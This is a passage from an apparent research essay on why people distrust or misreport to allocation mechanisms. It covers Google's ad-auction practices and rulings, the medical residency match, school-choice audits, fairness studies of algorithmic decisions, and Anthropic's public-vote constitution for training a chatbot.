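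Several exchanges switched to first-price auctions from 2017 on, and Google's followed in 2019. Distrust may have contributed, since advertisers can check a first-price bill against their own bid. But publishers had also begun to use header bidding, in which they collect and compare offers from several exchanges. PPC Land's *Court rules Google monopolized digital ad tech markets* dates header bidding to 2014 and 2015 and describes it as an attempt to reduce Google's advantages.

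Header bidding puts a second-price exchange at a disadvantage to first-price exchanges, even if everyone trusts it. Suppose one exchange receives bids of $10 and $3 and uses the second-price rule, so it offers the publisher $3. Another receives bids of $5 and $4 and uses the first-price rule, so it offers $5. The publisher sells through the second exchange, although the highest bidder was on the first. If the first exchange switched to the first-price rule, it would win the sale even if that bidder lowered their bid to $6. Once some exchanges had switched, the others therefore had a reason to follow that was unrelated to cheating.

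### What courts have found about Google

Google ran AdX, a large ad exchange; DFP, the software many publishers used to manage their advertising space; and tools advertisers used to buy that space. This gave Google several opportunities to change the result of an auction without customers noticing.

In a 2020 lawsuit, Texas and other states alleged that Google ran undisclosed programmes of this kind. One, called Bernanke, allegedly applied when the two highest bids came through Google's buying tool. With bids of $10, $8 and $5, the winning advertiser would pay $8, but the publisher would receive only $5 before fees. Google would put the other $3 into a pool and use it to raise its customers' bids in other auctions. The states also alleged that Google used advertisers' past bids to set individual price floors for them. Such floors would give advertisers a reason to hide their values even if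 Google applied each one exactly as set.

In a separate case filed in January 2023, the Justice Department alleged that Google had subverted competition for over 15 years through acquisitions and "anticompetitive auction manipulation". One programme at issue was Poirot, which Google introduced in 2017. PPC Land describes it as adjusting bids to favour AdX over rival exchanges. Google presented it as a way to protect advertisers from exchanges that didn't run true second-price auctions. Lower bids on a rival exchange could serve either purpose, so nobody can tell from the bids alone whether Google was protecting advertisers or weakening its competitors.

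In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in the federal case that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and unlawfully tied DFP to AdX, but she rejected a claim about advertiser ad networks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* quotes her finding that Google "willfully engaged in a series of anticompetitive acts" to gain and keep its power in those two markets.

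These findings are about competition. Monopolising an exchange and inventing second prices are separate acts, and a company can do either without the other. The opinion article *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) goes further, describing the ruling as finding that Google manipulated auctions through policies such as "Last Look" and "Unified Pricing Rules". The pricing rules, introduced in 2019, restricted publishers' ability to set higher floors for AdX than for its rivals. That could harm publishers and competitors without Google secretly departing from the announced auction format.

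On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order the sale of AdX. She also rejected a proposal to publish the code for DFP's final auction logic, EconoTimes reports. Instead, she ordered Google to make its products work with a competing auction tool and to give publishers more access to data, under independent oversight for six years. The European Commission, by contrast, has said that only the sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

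Public code would have let outsiders study the rule, but they would still have needed evidence that Google's servers ran it. Montoya reports that the American remedy relies on a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee. They may be able to examine records that individual advertisers can't see, but advertisers would then have to trust them.

### Other reasons the format is rare

Ausubel and Milgrom argue that the main obstacles arise when a seller offers several goods at once. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalizes Vickrey's auction, chooses the allocation with the highest total value and charges each winner for the value that their purchase denies to others. Bidding honestly remains optimal, but the prices can be surprisingly low.

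Ausubel and Milgrom consider a government selling two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 wants both and would pay $2 billion for the pair. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and would pay $2 billion for it. The mechanism gives them one each. Without bidder 2, the best use of the licences would still be worth $2 billion to the other bidders. With bidder 2 taking one, bidder 3 gets $2 billion of value from the other. Bidder 2's price is therefore

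$2 billion − $2 billion = 0.

Bidder 3 also pays nothing. Without bidder 3, the government would have earned $2 billion, so adding a competing bidder reduced its revenue to zero.

The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion. If bidders 2 and 3 valued a licence at only $0.5 billion each, they should both lose to bidder 1. But if each bid $2 billion, they would both win and pay nothing. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names.

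Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems disappear when every bidder regards the goods as substitutes. They arise here because bidder 1 has no use for one licence without the other. Such low revenue helps explain why governments avoid the VCG mechanism when goods are worth more together, but not why a dealer would avoid a second-price auction for a single painting. Complexity can't be the whole explanation either, because other package auctions have worked for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

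Collusion can be a problem even with a single object. In Rothkopf's example, two bidders value it at $100 and $90, and the first bribes the second to bid no more than $10. In a second-price auction, the first bidder can still bid $100, so the second gains nothing by breaking the agreement. In a first-price auction, the first bidder has to bid about $10 to benefit from the deal, so the second can win by breaking the agreement and bidding $11.

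A budget limit can make an honest bidder appear to distrust the seller. Rothkopf advised a bidder in a spectrum auction who valued a licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. The seller saw the bidder stop at $65 million and could not tell that the licence was worth more to them. In a sealed second-price auction, a researcher who somehow knew the bidder's value might mistake a $65 million bid for hedging against a dishonest seller.

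For single objects, the most convincing explanation other than distrust is that sellers already had a good substitute in the ascending auction. It normally sells to the same bidder at about the same price as a second-price auction, and the winner never has to reveal the most they would pay. Laboratory results from Kagel and colleagues suggest that it is also easier to understand. When bidders can take part at the same time, a seller has little reason to ask them for sealed bids. But this explanation partly overlaps with distrust, since one advantage of the ascending auction is that it gives the auctioneer less information to exploit.

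Some governments have combined Vickrey-style pricing with auctions in which prices rise. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, report that one such design, the combinatorial clock auction, was becoming more popular for large spectrum sales. Vickrey's pricing idea can therefore spread even where sealed second-price auctions do not.

### What a choice of format can reveal

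It is hard to tell whether distrust explains why the VCG mechanism and the simple second-price auction are rare. Rothkopf describes a similar difficulty in ranking the VCG mechanism's practical problems, which he compares to asking which of 13 bullets killed a shooting victim. A seller may choose another format because bidders fear cheating or outsiders, because bidders can collude, or because an ascending auction is easier to run.

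A format can also survive when many people distrust it. Trenchard continued to send postal bids, but chose his dealers carefully and bid less. Others may have stopped bidding, and they would be missing from any record of bids. Sellers may also be wrong to believe that bidders are suspicious. The stamp trade is therefore good evidence that some bidders hedged, but it provides no estimate of how many did or by how much.

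Changing how easily bidders can check a rule would reveal more about their distrust than changing the rule itself. Suppose an exchange kept its second-price auction but gave a random half of its advertisers cryptographic proofs that the price followed the rule. These proofs could keep the bids as private as before. If those advertisers then bid more than the rest, that would be evidence that they had doubted the price.

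## What applicants to residencies and schools believe and do

Stamp collectors could only guess whether a dealer followed the second-price rule, but American medical students could check some of what they were told about the residency match. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match, used to give them a worked example of its algorithm. In the late 1970s Kevin Jon Williams, a student at Johns Hopkins, worked through the example and found that the official advice to students was wrong.

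### The dispute over the residency match

The NRMP told students that its algorithm gave them the best possible outcome and that they should rank programmes honestly. But the algorithm favoured hospitals because they made the proposals. A student could sometimes get a better match by leaving acceptable programmes off the list, as Ana could by leaving out North.

Williams and his co-authors published the problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a critic's history of the dispute, says that the NRMP then removed the example and the detailed description of the algorithm from its materials for students. It also describes a letter from the 1970s, not made public until 2007, in which the NRMP's mathematical consultant, Elliott Peranson, acknowledged that the algorithm favoured hospitals.

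Williams returned to the subject in *Academic Medicine* in 1995, accusing the NRMP of having known about the bias since at least 1976 and about the incentive to misreport since 1984. If he was right, its later assurances are hard to excuse as the kind of genuine mistake Li describes. Defenders of the NRMP saw the algorithm as an outgrowth of ordinary recruitment, in which hospitals make the offers. They could also point out that the real match was more complicated than the theory, since it had to place couples together and find some applicants both a first-year and a second-year post.

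In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, Roth and Peranson recall a "crisis of confidence" in the match. Student groups campaigned for a new algorithm. Medical schools' advisers reported that many students thought the match did not serve their interests, and that students were discussing ways to rank strategically. This evidence is second-hand, but it describes students planning to hedge because they had stopped believing the match's operator.

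The NRMP commissioned Roth and Peranson to design an algorithm in which applicants propose and to compare it with the old one. Peranson was the NRMP's own consultant and had co-written the published reply to Williams, so the study was less independent than Möller implies by calling it an independent verification of Williams's claim.

Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, reran the matches of 1987 and 1993 to 1996 with both algorithms, using the lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted. Over the five years, 91 of about 111,000 applicants (fewer than 1 in 1,000) would have received a different post, and 65 of those 91 would have done better when applicants proposed.

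Students might already have been gaming the old algorithm so well that their lists hid the size of the problem. To test this, Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everyone's real preferences. With more than 10,000 applicants who each ranked 15 programmes, the choice of algorithm again affected fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants, even when preferences were unrelated to one another. Applicants can attend only a limited number of interviews, which in a large market leaves very few alternative stable matchings. So students rarely had anything to gain by misreporting. They had no way of knowing how rare the opportunities were, though, and may have misreported anyway.

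The NRMP's board voted for the new algorithm in May 1997, and the NRMP first used it in March 1998. The algorithm is still not perfectly strategy-proof, because of couples and linked posts. According to *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016), between zero and nine students a year could have gained by misreporting their preferences under it.

In this dispute, Williams accused the NRMP of misdescribing what its algorithm did for students, not of secretly running a different one. A student who had been badly advised could still have sincerely answered yes when asked whether the NRMP ran its algorithm honestly.

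### A test match for medical students

Rees-Jones and Skowronek studied that question nearly 20 years after the reform in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*. They recruited students through 25 medical schools in 2017, after the students had submitted their real lists and before the results came out. Of the about 3,300 students invited, 1,714 completed the study and met its conditions.

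Each student took part in a simulated match with 49 invented competitors and five invented residency programmes of ten places each. A place at the best programme earned a $50 gift card, the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, and a student who matched nowhere got $5. The instructions stated that the match used the NRMP's standard algorithm and linked to the NRMP's training materials. Every student had some chance at every programme, so the best strategy was to list all five in order of value.

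Of the 1,714 students, 399 (23.3 percent) misreported their preferences. Nearly two-thirds of these listed all five programmes in the wrong order, 28 percent left some out, and the rest did both. The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, about a fifth less than the $22.80 earned by those who reported truthfully. Part of the difference came from test scores, which the researchers assigned at random and which influenced how the programmes ranked students. Students with low scores both earned less and misreported more.

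Misreporting in the experiment seems to be related to misreporting in the real match. Among students who said they had misreported to the NRMP, 33.0 percent also misreported in the experiment, compared with 22.6 percent of the others.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek then compared students' behaviour with their answers to three questions about trust.

| What students were asked to trust | Share who did not | Truthful reporting among those who did trust, compared with those who did not |
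|---|---|---|
| The NRMP to run the algorithm honestly | 2.7% | 5 points higher (not significant) |
| Residencies to rank students on a truthful assessment of quality | 42.0% | 5 points lower (significant) |
| Other students to rank truthfully | 63.4% | No difference |

Only about 46 students distrusted the NRMP, too few for a precise comparison. The result is consistent with trust raising truthful reporting by as much as 18 points or lowering it by as much as 8. The question was also about the NRMP, but Rees-Jones and Skowronek ran the simulated match themselves. A student could suspect the NRMP of cheating without suspecting two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania.

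The other two answers show that general cynicism had little to do with misreporting. Most students expected their peers to lie, but these students were as truthful as the rest. Students who trusted residencies were slightly less truthful than those who did not, the opposite of what we would expect if distrustful students were misreporting as a hedge.

Advice predicted behaviour better. Students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were 12 percentage points more likely to report their preferences truthfully. But the advice was not randomly assigned, so these students may have been more careful to begin with.

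### What applicants say about their lists

In an earlier survey, Rees-Jones asked students whether the list they sent to the NRMP in 2012 matched their true preferences. Of 561 students at 23 schools, 17 percent said no. Only 5 percent said they ranked strategically, and two people thought they had made a mistake. The remaining 11 percent gave some other reason, often a partner or a preferred city. Many of these students had probably reported their preferences accurately but took "true preferences" to mean their opinion of the training.

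Sixteen students in the survey also said that someone at an interview had offered to rank them higher in return for a high ranking, which the NRMP forbids. Three of the sixteen said their lists were not truthful, so such offers can't account for much of the misreporting in that survey.

Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, in *Misunderstanding the Match*, put hypothetical cases to students at one Midwestern medical school. Of the 135 who answered, 31 (23 percent) said they would move a programme down their list if they learned that it had ranked them low. Moving it down gains them nothing under deferred acceptance, though it could make sense under immediate acceptance. These students may have confused the two procedures, or heard the correct explanation and not believed it.

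### Applicants who turned down free money

Researchers can rarely tell from a submitted list that it misstates the applicant's preferences, but admissions to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel made this possible. From 2014, a new match based on deferred acceptance let applicants rank the same programme twice, with a scholarship and without. The master's scholarships ranged from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year, carried prestige and had no conditions attached, so almost every applicant should prefer a place with a scholarship to the same place without one.

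Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined 704 preference lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5 percent), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had repeatedly told applicants that it was best to rank honestly and that departments would not see their lists.

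An applicant who doubted those assurances might have done exactly this. Suppose an applicant values a place at 100 and a scholarship at a further 20, and thinks the chance of winning the scholarship is s. Leaving it off the list then costs 20s on average. Suppose the applicant also suspects, with probability p, that asking for money secretly lowers the chance of getting a place by 10 percentage points, a loss of 10. Leaving the scholarship off is worthwhile if

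10p > 20s, or p > 2s.

An applicant with a 5 percent chance of a scholarship would have reason to misreport only if they saw more than a 10 percent chance that the announced rules were false. For an applicant with a 1 percent chance, the threshold falls to 2 percent. Distrust could therefore explain why weaker applicants misreported more often in Israel, where those whom no programme would accept were about twice as likely to misreport.

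But weak applicants misreport in the laboratory too. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Li in which students ranked four cash prizes after learning their own priority, a random number from 1 to 10. The students misreported 29 percent of the time, and each extra point of priority reduced the rate by nearly 4 percentage points. A random number gives students no reason to think the experimenter is dishonest, but it does affect how much money they are likely to lose by misreporting, which would magnify the effects of both confusion and suspicion.

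After the 2015 match, the researchers reached 292 applicants by telephone. Those who had misreported about funding mostly said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve their odds of admission. Only three blamed misunderstanding or mistrust of the system. Of the 59 who said they had moved some programme up or down, three gave lack of trust as the reason.

These answers may not be fully reliable. Of the 53 respondents who clearly misreported their preference for funding in their lists, only 29 admitted it. The callers also said they were working for the administrators of the match, so an applicant who distrusted the administrators had little reason to say so.

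An anonymous survey after the 2014 match reminded applicants that ranking programmes where they had a better chance gave no strategic advantage, then asked whether they thought it did. Eighteen percent said yes, and most of those could not explain why. They had rejected a true statement from the operator, but without a reason, their answer is not enough to establish distrust.

### What parents heard and what they believed

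Gross, DeArmond and Denice interviewed parents in Denver and New Orleans for a 2015 report, which Hassidim and colleagues quote. None of the parents could explain how the matching algorithm worked. Many had received the official advice to fill every line of the form in their true order of preference, but the report found that "few parents actually trusted this message". They acted instead on their own inaccurate theories of how the match worked.

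These interviews are the clearest evidence that families disbelieve what a school district tells them. They don't show how common this disbelief is, or that parents thought anyone was cheating. A parent can think officials are honest and still think their advice suits the district better than the child. The report suggested letting parents try mock lotteries, partly to reduce the sense that "a distant (and unsympathetic) computer" was deciding. Parents can dislike having a computer decide without suspecting that it breaks its rule.

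### Violations that auditors and a tutor found

Families who suspect that admissions are rigged are sometimes right. In February 2018 the inspector general of Chicago's public schools published an audit of elementary admissions for 2016–17. It covered more than 18,200 enrolments that went, or should have gone, through the district's choice programme. WTTW News reported that nearly 6,900 of them, or 38 percent, failed the audit. Of the 421 schools, 93 percent had at least one failed admission and close to two-thirds had ten or more, according to Education Week (2018).

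The failures had many causes. Grigoryan and Möller quote the inspector general's interviews with principals of 30 schools. Many did not know all the rules, which were scattered across several documents or offices, while others "knew the rules and broke them". Some principals turned away children with poor attendance or favoured the children of district employees. One improperly admitted four of her own children, a niece and a nephew. Other failures may have been only missing paperwork, so the 38 percent figure does not measure corruption.

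Much of this happened when principals admitted children outside the official process. A central algorithm can still run perfectly while this goes on. Under a strategy-proof rule, a family that changes its list because it suspects such admissions is making a mistake, even if the suspicion is correct. If a principal gives away five places in advance, fewer remain for everyone else, but ranking schools honestly is still the best way to compete for them.

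Boston's errors were in the information used to decide admissions. In 2020 the district admitted that it had wrongly kept dozens of students out of its selective exam schools, and blamed poor internal communication. A tutor had noticed that a student's grades did not match the official admissions score. Möller writes that a similar error appeared in 2023, despite an external audit. Grigoryan and Möller write that the district wrongly excluded students in the later case, but in the *Boston Globe* article they cite, the district miscalculated grades and wrongly told students they were eligible to apply.

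The tutor needed only one student's records to find the mistake. Under deferred acceptance, subtler breaches can go undetected unless everyone pools their information, but neither city's failures were of that kind. In Chicago, it took an audit of the whole district to reveal the scale of the problem, which no family could have seen from its own result.

### How much misreporting distrust could explain

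A rough estimate from the American test match suggests that distrust of the NRMP explains little of the misreporting. At the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, distrust makes a student 18 percentage points more likely to misreport. Among the 46 students who distrusted the NRMP, that would account for about eight people, or 2 percent of the 399 who misreported. Even if all 46 had misreported because of distrust, they would make up only 12 percent of that total, and the figures imply that about seven in ten of them reported truthfully.

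This estimate may be too low, because a yes-or-no question can miss students with mild doubts. A student who thinks the NRMP is 95 percent likely to be honest will probably answer yes. If a fifth of all students had such doubts, and these raised misreporting by 10 percentage points, that would add another 34 people, or 9 percent. Distrust of the clearinghouse therefore looks like a minor cause of misreporting among American medical students, though not necessarily a negligible one. This conclusion is less certain for parents, whose school districts have worse records and who have had far less training in how the match works.

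Most misreporters in the test match did not shorten their lists but put programmes in the wrong order. They might do this if they thought that programmes reward applicants for ranking them first. Their misreports fit less well with a suspicion that the NRMP secretly lets hospitals propose again, which a student who remembered the 1995 dispute might have. In theory, any applicant who can gain by misreporting to such an algorithm can do so by cutting off the bottom of an otherwise honest list.

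Neither the lists applicants submit nor the reasons they give can show why they hold that belief. One applicant may hold it because they never understood deferred acceptance, and another because they understood it but think the clearinghouse does something else. Both submit the same list, and both can truthfully say afterwards that they wanted to improve their chances. It would be more useful to ask applicants what they think happens to their second choice when their first rejects them, and then what the clearinghouse has told them happens. An applicant who gives two different answers has understood the rule but doesn't believe it.

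## What studies of perceived fairness show about accepting algorithmic decisions

An applicant may trust a clearinghouse completely but think its rule unfair, or doubt it but still accept the place it assigns. Psychologists study such reactions as procedural justice, which means how fair people think a decision process is, regardless of the outcome they receive. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) summarise evidence that a fair result matters more for people's satisfaction with a decision, while a fair process matters more for their opinion of the institution that made it.

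### Having a say

Thibaut and Walker argued in 1975 that people judge a procedure by how much control it gives them. In a court case, process control includes choosing what evidence the judge hears, and outcome control includes the right to appeal. In 1980, Leventhal proposed broader criteria, including that decision-makers should treat people consistently "across persons and over time", consider the concerns of everyone affected, and correct their mistakes. An operator that secretly breaks its rule violates the consistency criterion, but participants with an innocent explanation for what they see have no reason to rate the operator lower.

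People seem to value having a say even when it can't change the outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenters fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late to change the target still rated it fairer than those who had no chance to comment.

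Folger described an opposite result, the frustration effect, in which people who discover that their opinions had no influence become angrier than if nobody had asked them. Asking for opinions without acting on them may therefore help or harm an operator, depending on what it promised and whether people find out. An AI company that consults its users and ignores them risks this anger only if the users can tell they were ignored.

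### Dividing food by algorithm

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested explanation and outcome control with 71 people in 23 groups. Each group divided snacks and drinks that its members could keep. Members privately gave points to the items, and the website Spliddit searched for the division that maximized the product of everyone's points. Multiplying the points instead of adding them heavily penalizes divisions that leave anyone with very little.

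Members first rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7. They then saw a diagram of how the algorithm worked and a table of everyone's points and items, and rated the result again. Finally, they could try other divisions on screen, discuss them and change the result before giving a third rating.

| What people rated, and their first rating | At first | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
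|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, rated 6 or 7 at first (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, rated lower at first (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Whole division, rated 6 or 7 at first (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Whole division, rated lower at first (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nothing has changed. This may be why the explanation seems to have disappointed satisfied people and reassured dissatisfied ones. Averages across all 71 people avoid this problem. The explanation lowered people's average rating of their own shares from 5.38 to 5.19 and raised their average rating of the whole division from 4.79 to 5.04. After they had a chance to change the result, the averages rose to 6.00 and 5.92.

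Only five of the 23 groups changed anything. Seventeen people said that trying alternatives showed them the limits of what was possible, and 26 valued the human acknowledgement that came with discussion. Every group went through the stages in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't separate the effect of control from the effect of discussion.

The explanation also led twelve people to blame any bad result on whoever had assigned the points, not on the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". During the discussions, seven people found it hard to complain because their published points seemed to show that they had done well.

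Explanations can also help people to game a rule. Suppose Dina values chocolate, crisps and a drink at 50, 30 and 20 points, Eli values them at 60, 30 and 10, and the rule picks the division with the highest product of their reported totals. If both report honestly, Eli gets the chocolate and Dina gets the rest (50 × 60 = 3,000). If Dina instead reports 70, 0 and 30, the product for that division falls to 30 × 60 = 1,800, and the rule gives her the chocolate and the drink (100 × 30 = 3,000). Dina then gets items worth 70 to her instead of 50, while Eli's share falls from 60 to 30.

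To find this lie, Dina needs to know the rule and roughly how Eli will report. The explanation in the experiment gave participants both, but too late for them to use. Lee and colleagues recognise that people might manipulate later divisions. Some participants did put all their points on one or two items, but the researchers didn't know how much participants valued the items, so they could not tell whether these participants were being strategic or strongly preferred those items.

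### Letting people build the rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave people control over the rule itself. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Over a year, staff, donors, charities and volunteers built computer models of their own priorities, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by scoring factors such as distance and poverty. Twenty-three people began and 15 completed all the individual sessions.

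For each donation, every model ranks the charities. The Borda rule gives a charity one point for each charity ranked below it and adds up the points across models. A staff member sees the leading charities and makes the final choice.

In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than staff had. The Gini index, which is 0 when every charity receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all, fell from 68 to 42. The median journey also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation does not show whether staff would follow the recommendations.

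Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) report that in interviews every participant said the organisation's openness and concern for fairness had improved their trust. These were volunteers who had spent hours with the researchers, and one called the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust them. Another participant trusted the organisation less because she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, though she still considered the jointly built algorithm fair.

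Nearly everyone liked that a person made the final decision. One staff member said a computer would never know which charity loved peaches and baked pies with them. But this discretion makes the rule harder to check. A charity that loses a donation despite a high ranking can't tell whether the dispatcher used local knowledge or favoured a friend.

The Borda rule is not strategy-proof either. Suppose one person ranks three charities A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. A and B tie with three points each. If the first person falsely puts B last, B falls to two points and A wins. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, but the researchers did not test whether anyone had exaggerated.

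### What job seekers choose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hypothetical hiring systems, eight times each. The researchers randomly varied the systems' features to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people choose it |
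|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can ask for a human review | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

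The appeal's effect on choices changed by less than three points between error rates of 10 and 30 percent. If people valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, a review that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would help 50 people at the 10 percent rate and 150 at the 30 percent rate. Wang and colleagues infer that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, as Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students seemed to. But respondents did not learn how well the review worked, and some might have doubted that a company with many wrongful rejections would review them competently.

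*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes design sessions in which participants from the lending platform Kiva also repeatedly brought up the desire for control.

Job seekers gave the least weight to the bias audit, the only feature that involved an outside checker. They might still value proof that a company had followed its rule in their own case, because a bias audit compares groups of applicants and doesn't let individuals check or challenge a rejection.

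### A rule that people can game

Hermstrüwer's *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (2019) measured both fairness and honesty. In a laboratory in Bonn, 235 participants applied for places at four imaginary universities under either deferred acceptance or immediate acceptance (the "Boston" mechanism). The payments for each place gave everyone the same true preference order, so any other ranking was a misreport.

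Participants received the rules, advice about how to rank, or both. Those who received advice were told that misreporting could never help under deferred acceptance, or how it might help under immediate acceptance.

| Instructions | Honest rankings under deferred acceptance | Honest rankings under immediate acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 53% | 51% |
| Advice only | 85% | 33% |
| Rules and advice | 85% | 26% |

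Participants who received advice under immediate acceptance rated the outcomes as fairer than did participants who received only the rules under deferred acceptance. These groups differed in both their mechanism and their instructions. When participants with both rules and advice are compared across mechanisms, the estimated difference is about a fifth smaller. When those with only advice are compared, the difference is less than half as large and too small to distinguish from chance. Ratings of the procedure itself did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides only limited evidence that people prefer immediate acceptance, the manipulable mechanism.

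Hermstrüwer suggests that people may like immediate acceptance because they can improve their result by acting cleverly. If so, many participants overestimated their control. Among those who received advice, only 22 percent of those with high priority and 67 percent of those with low priority used the ranking that theory recommends.

The advice under deferred acceptance raised honest reporting by 32 percentage points but had no significant effect on any fairness rating. Participants also did not rate explanations that included the advice as more trustworthy. A school district that relied on a satisfaction survey would have wrongly concluded that the advice had no effect.

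### Fairness, acceptance and honesty

Researchers often treat a higher fairness rating as a sign that a system works better, but the main studies measured different things.

| Study | Feeling that it is fair | Accepting the decision | Reporting honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, food division | Ratings | Whether groups changed the result | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues, *WeBuildAI* | Interviews | Attitudes only, with no live decisions | Not measured |
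| Wang and colleagues | Not measured separately | Hypothetical choices and ratings of acceptability | Not measured |
| Hermstrüwer | Ratings | Not measured | Rankings compared with known preferences |

People can accept a decision because they have no alternative, or because they manipulated the procedure and are happy with the result. For example, a chatbot user who moved the result closer to their own view by exaggerating might well rate it as fairer than an honest user would. Trust doesn't guarantee honesty, since many medical students in the test match trusted the clearinghouse and still misreported their preferences.

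The operator could not break the rule in any of these studies, so none shows whether fairer treatment reduces hedging. Even Hermstrüwer's result concerns advice about a rule that the software always followed.

### Trust that an operator has not earned

Fairness ratings can change while the procedure stays the same. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which telling people that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups slightly lowered their fairness ratings of hiring procedures. Wang and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and co-authors in which people became much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much.

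An operator could therefore consult people, explain its rule politely, and gain trust that it doesn't deserve. Lee and colleagues also warn in their food study that if a company learns that transparency upsets the people who do worst, it could tell them less instead of treating them better.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that people may also reject a process that is fair by an objective standard. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) try to guard against both this error and the opposite one, accepting an unfair process. They argue that a fair system must be formally verifiable, and that the people it affects must also judge it fair on the basis of accurate information. Their framework is at an early stage, and they have not tested it yet.

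One way to apply this idea is to give an operator credit for an explanation only if its recipients could discover that it was false. The diagram in the food experiment failed this test because it would have looked the same if Spliddit had used another rule. Participants said it did not by itself make them trust the algorithm. The table came closer to passing. Members could recognise their own points, ask the others about theirs, and try different divisions to see if any scored better. Three people dividing five items have only 243 possible divisions to check, but seven people dividing 12 items have nearly 14 billion, so they would need software they trusted to do the checking.

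The table also lowered some people's ratings by showing that shares were less equal than they had assumed. This is a point in its favour, because people cannot learn whether an operator deserves trust from an explanation that can only raise it.

People seem to most value having a human who can use judgement, which could conflict with a strict requirement for checkable explanations. 412 Food Rescue could reduce this conflict by publishing the algorithm's ranking for each donation, the dispatcher's choice and the reason for any override. Charities could not verify every reason, but they could see how often dispatchers overrode the ranking and which charities benefited.

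## What AI developers have shown about the effect of public input

After a company asks the public how its chatbot should behave, it has to combine the answers, write the result into a rule, train a model on the rule and release the model before the answers can affect anyone. The people it asked see their own answers and the released chatbot, but what they know about the steps in between depends on what the company publishes.

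### A constitution chosen by vote

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used public opinion to train a model. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a model to prefer responses that fit it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

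The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers told them in the instructions that the result would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not satisfy, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.

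To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. The score of a statement s is the estimated share of group A that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of group B that does:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s).

The groups had 708 and 386 members, for a total of 1,094, which is more than the stated number of participants. Huang and colleagues published the voting data, so outsiders can look into the difference.

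Multiplying the shares lowers the score of a statement that one group dislikes. Suppose everyone votes on two statements. The first is supported by 95 percent of the larger group and 75 percent of the smaller one, and the second by 86 and 85 percent respectively. The first has slightly more support overall (88 percent against 86) but a lower score (0.71 against 0.73). The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have entered the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but that description omits this protection for the smaller group.

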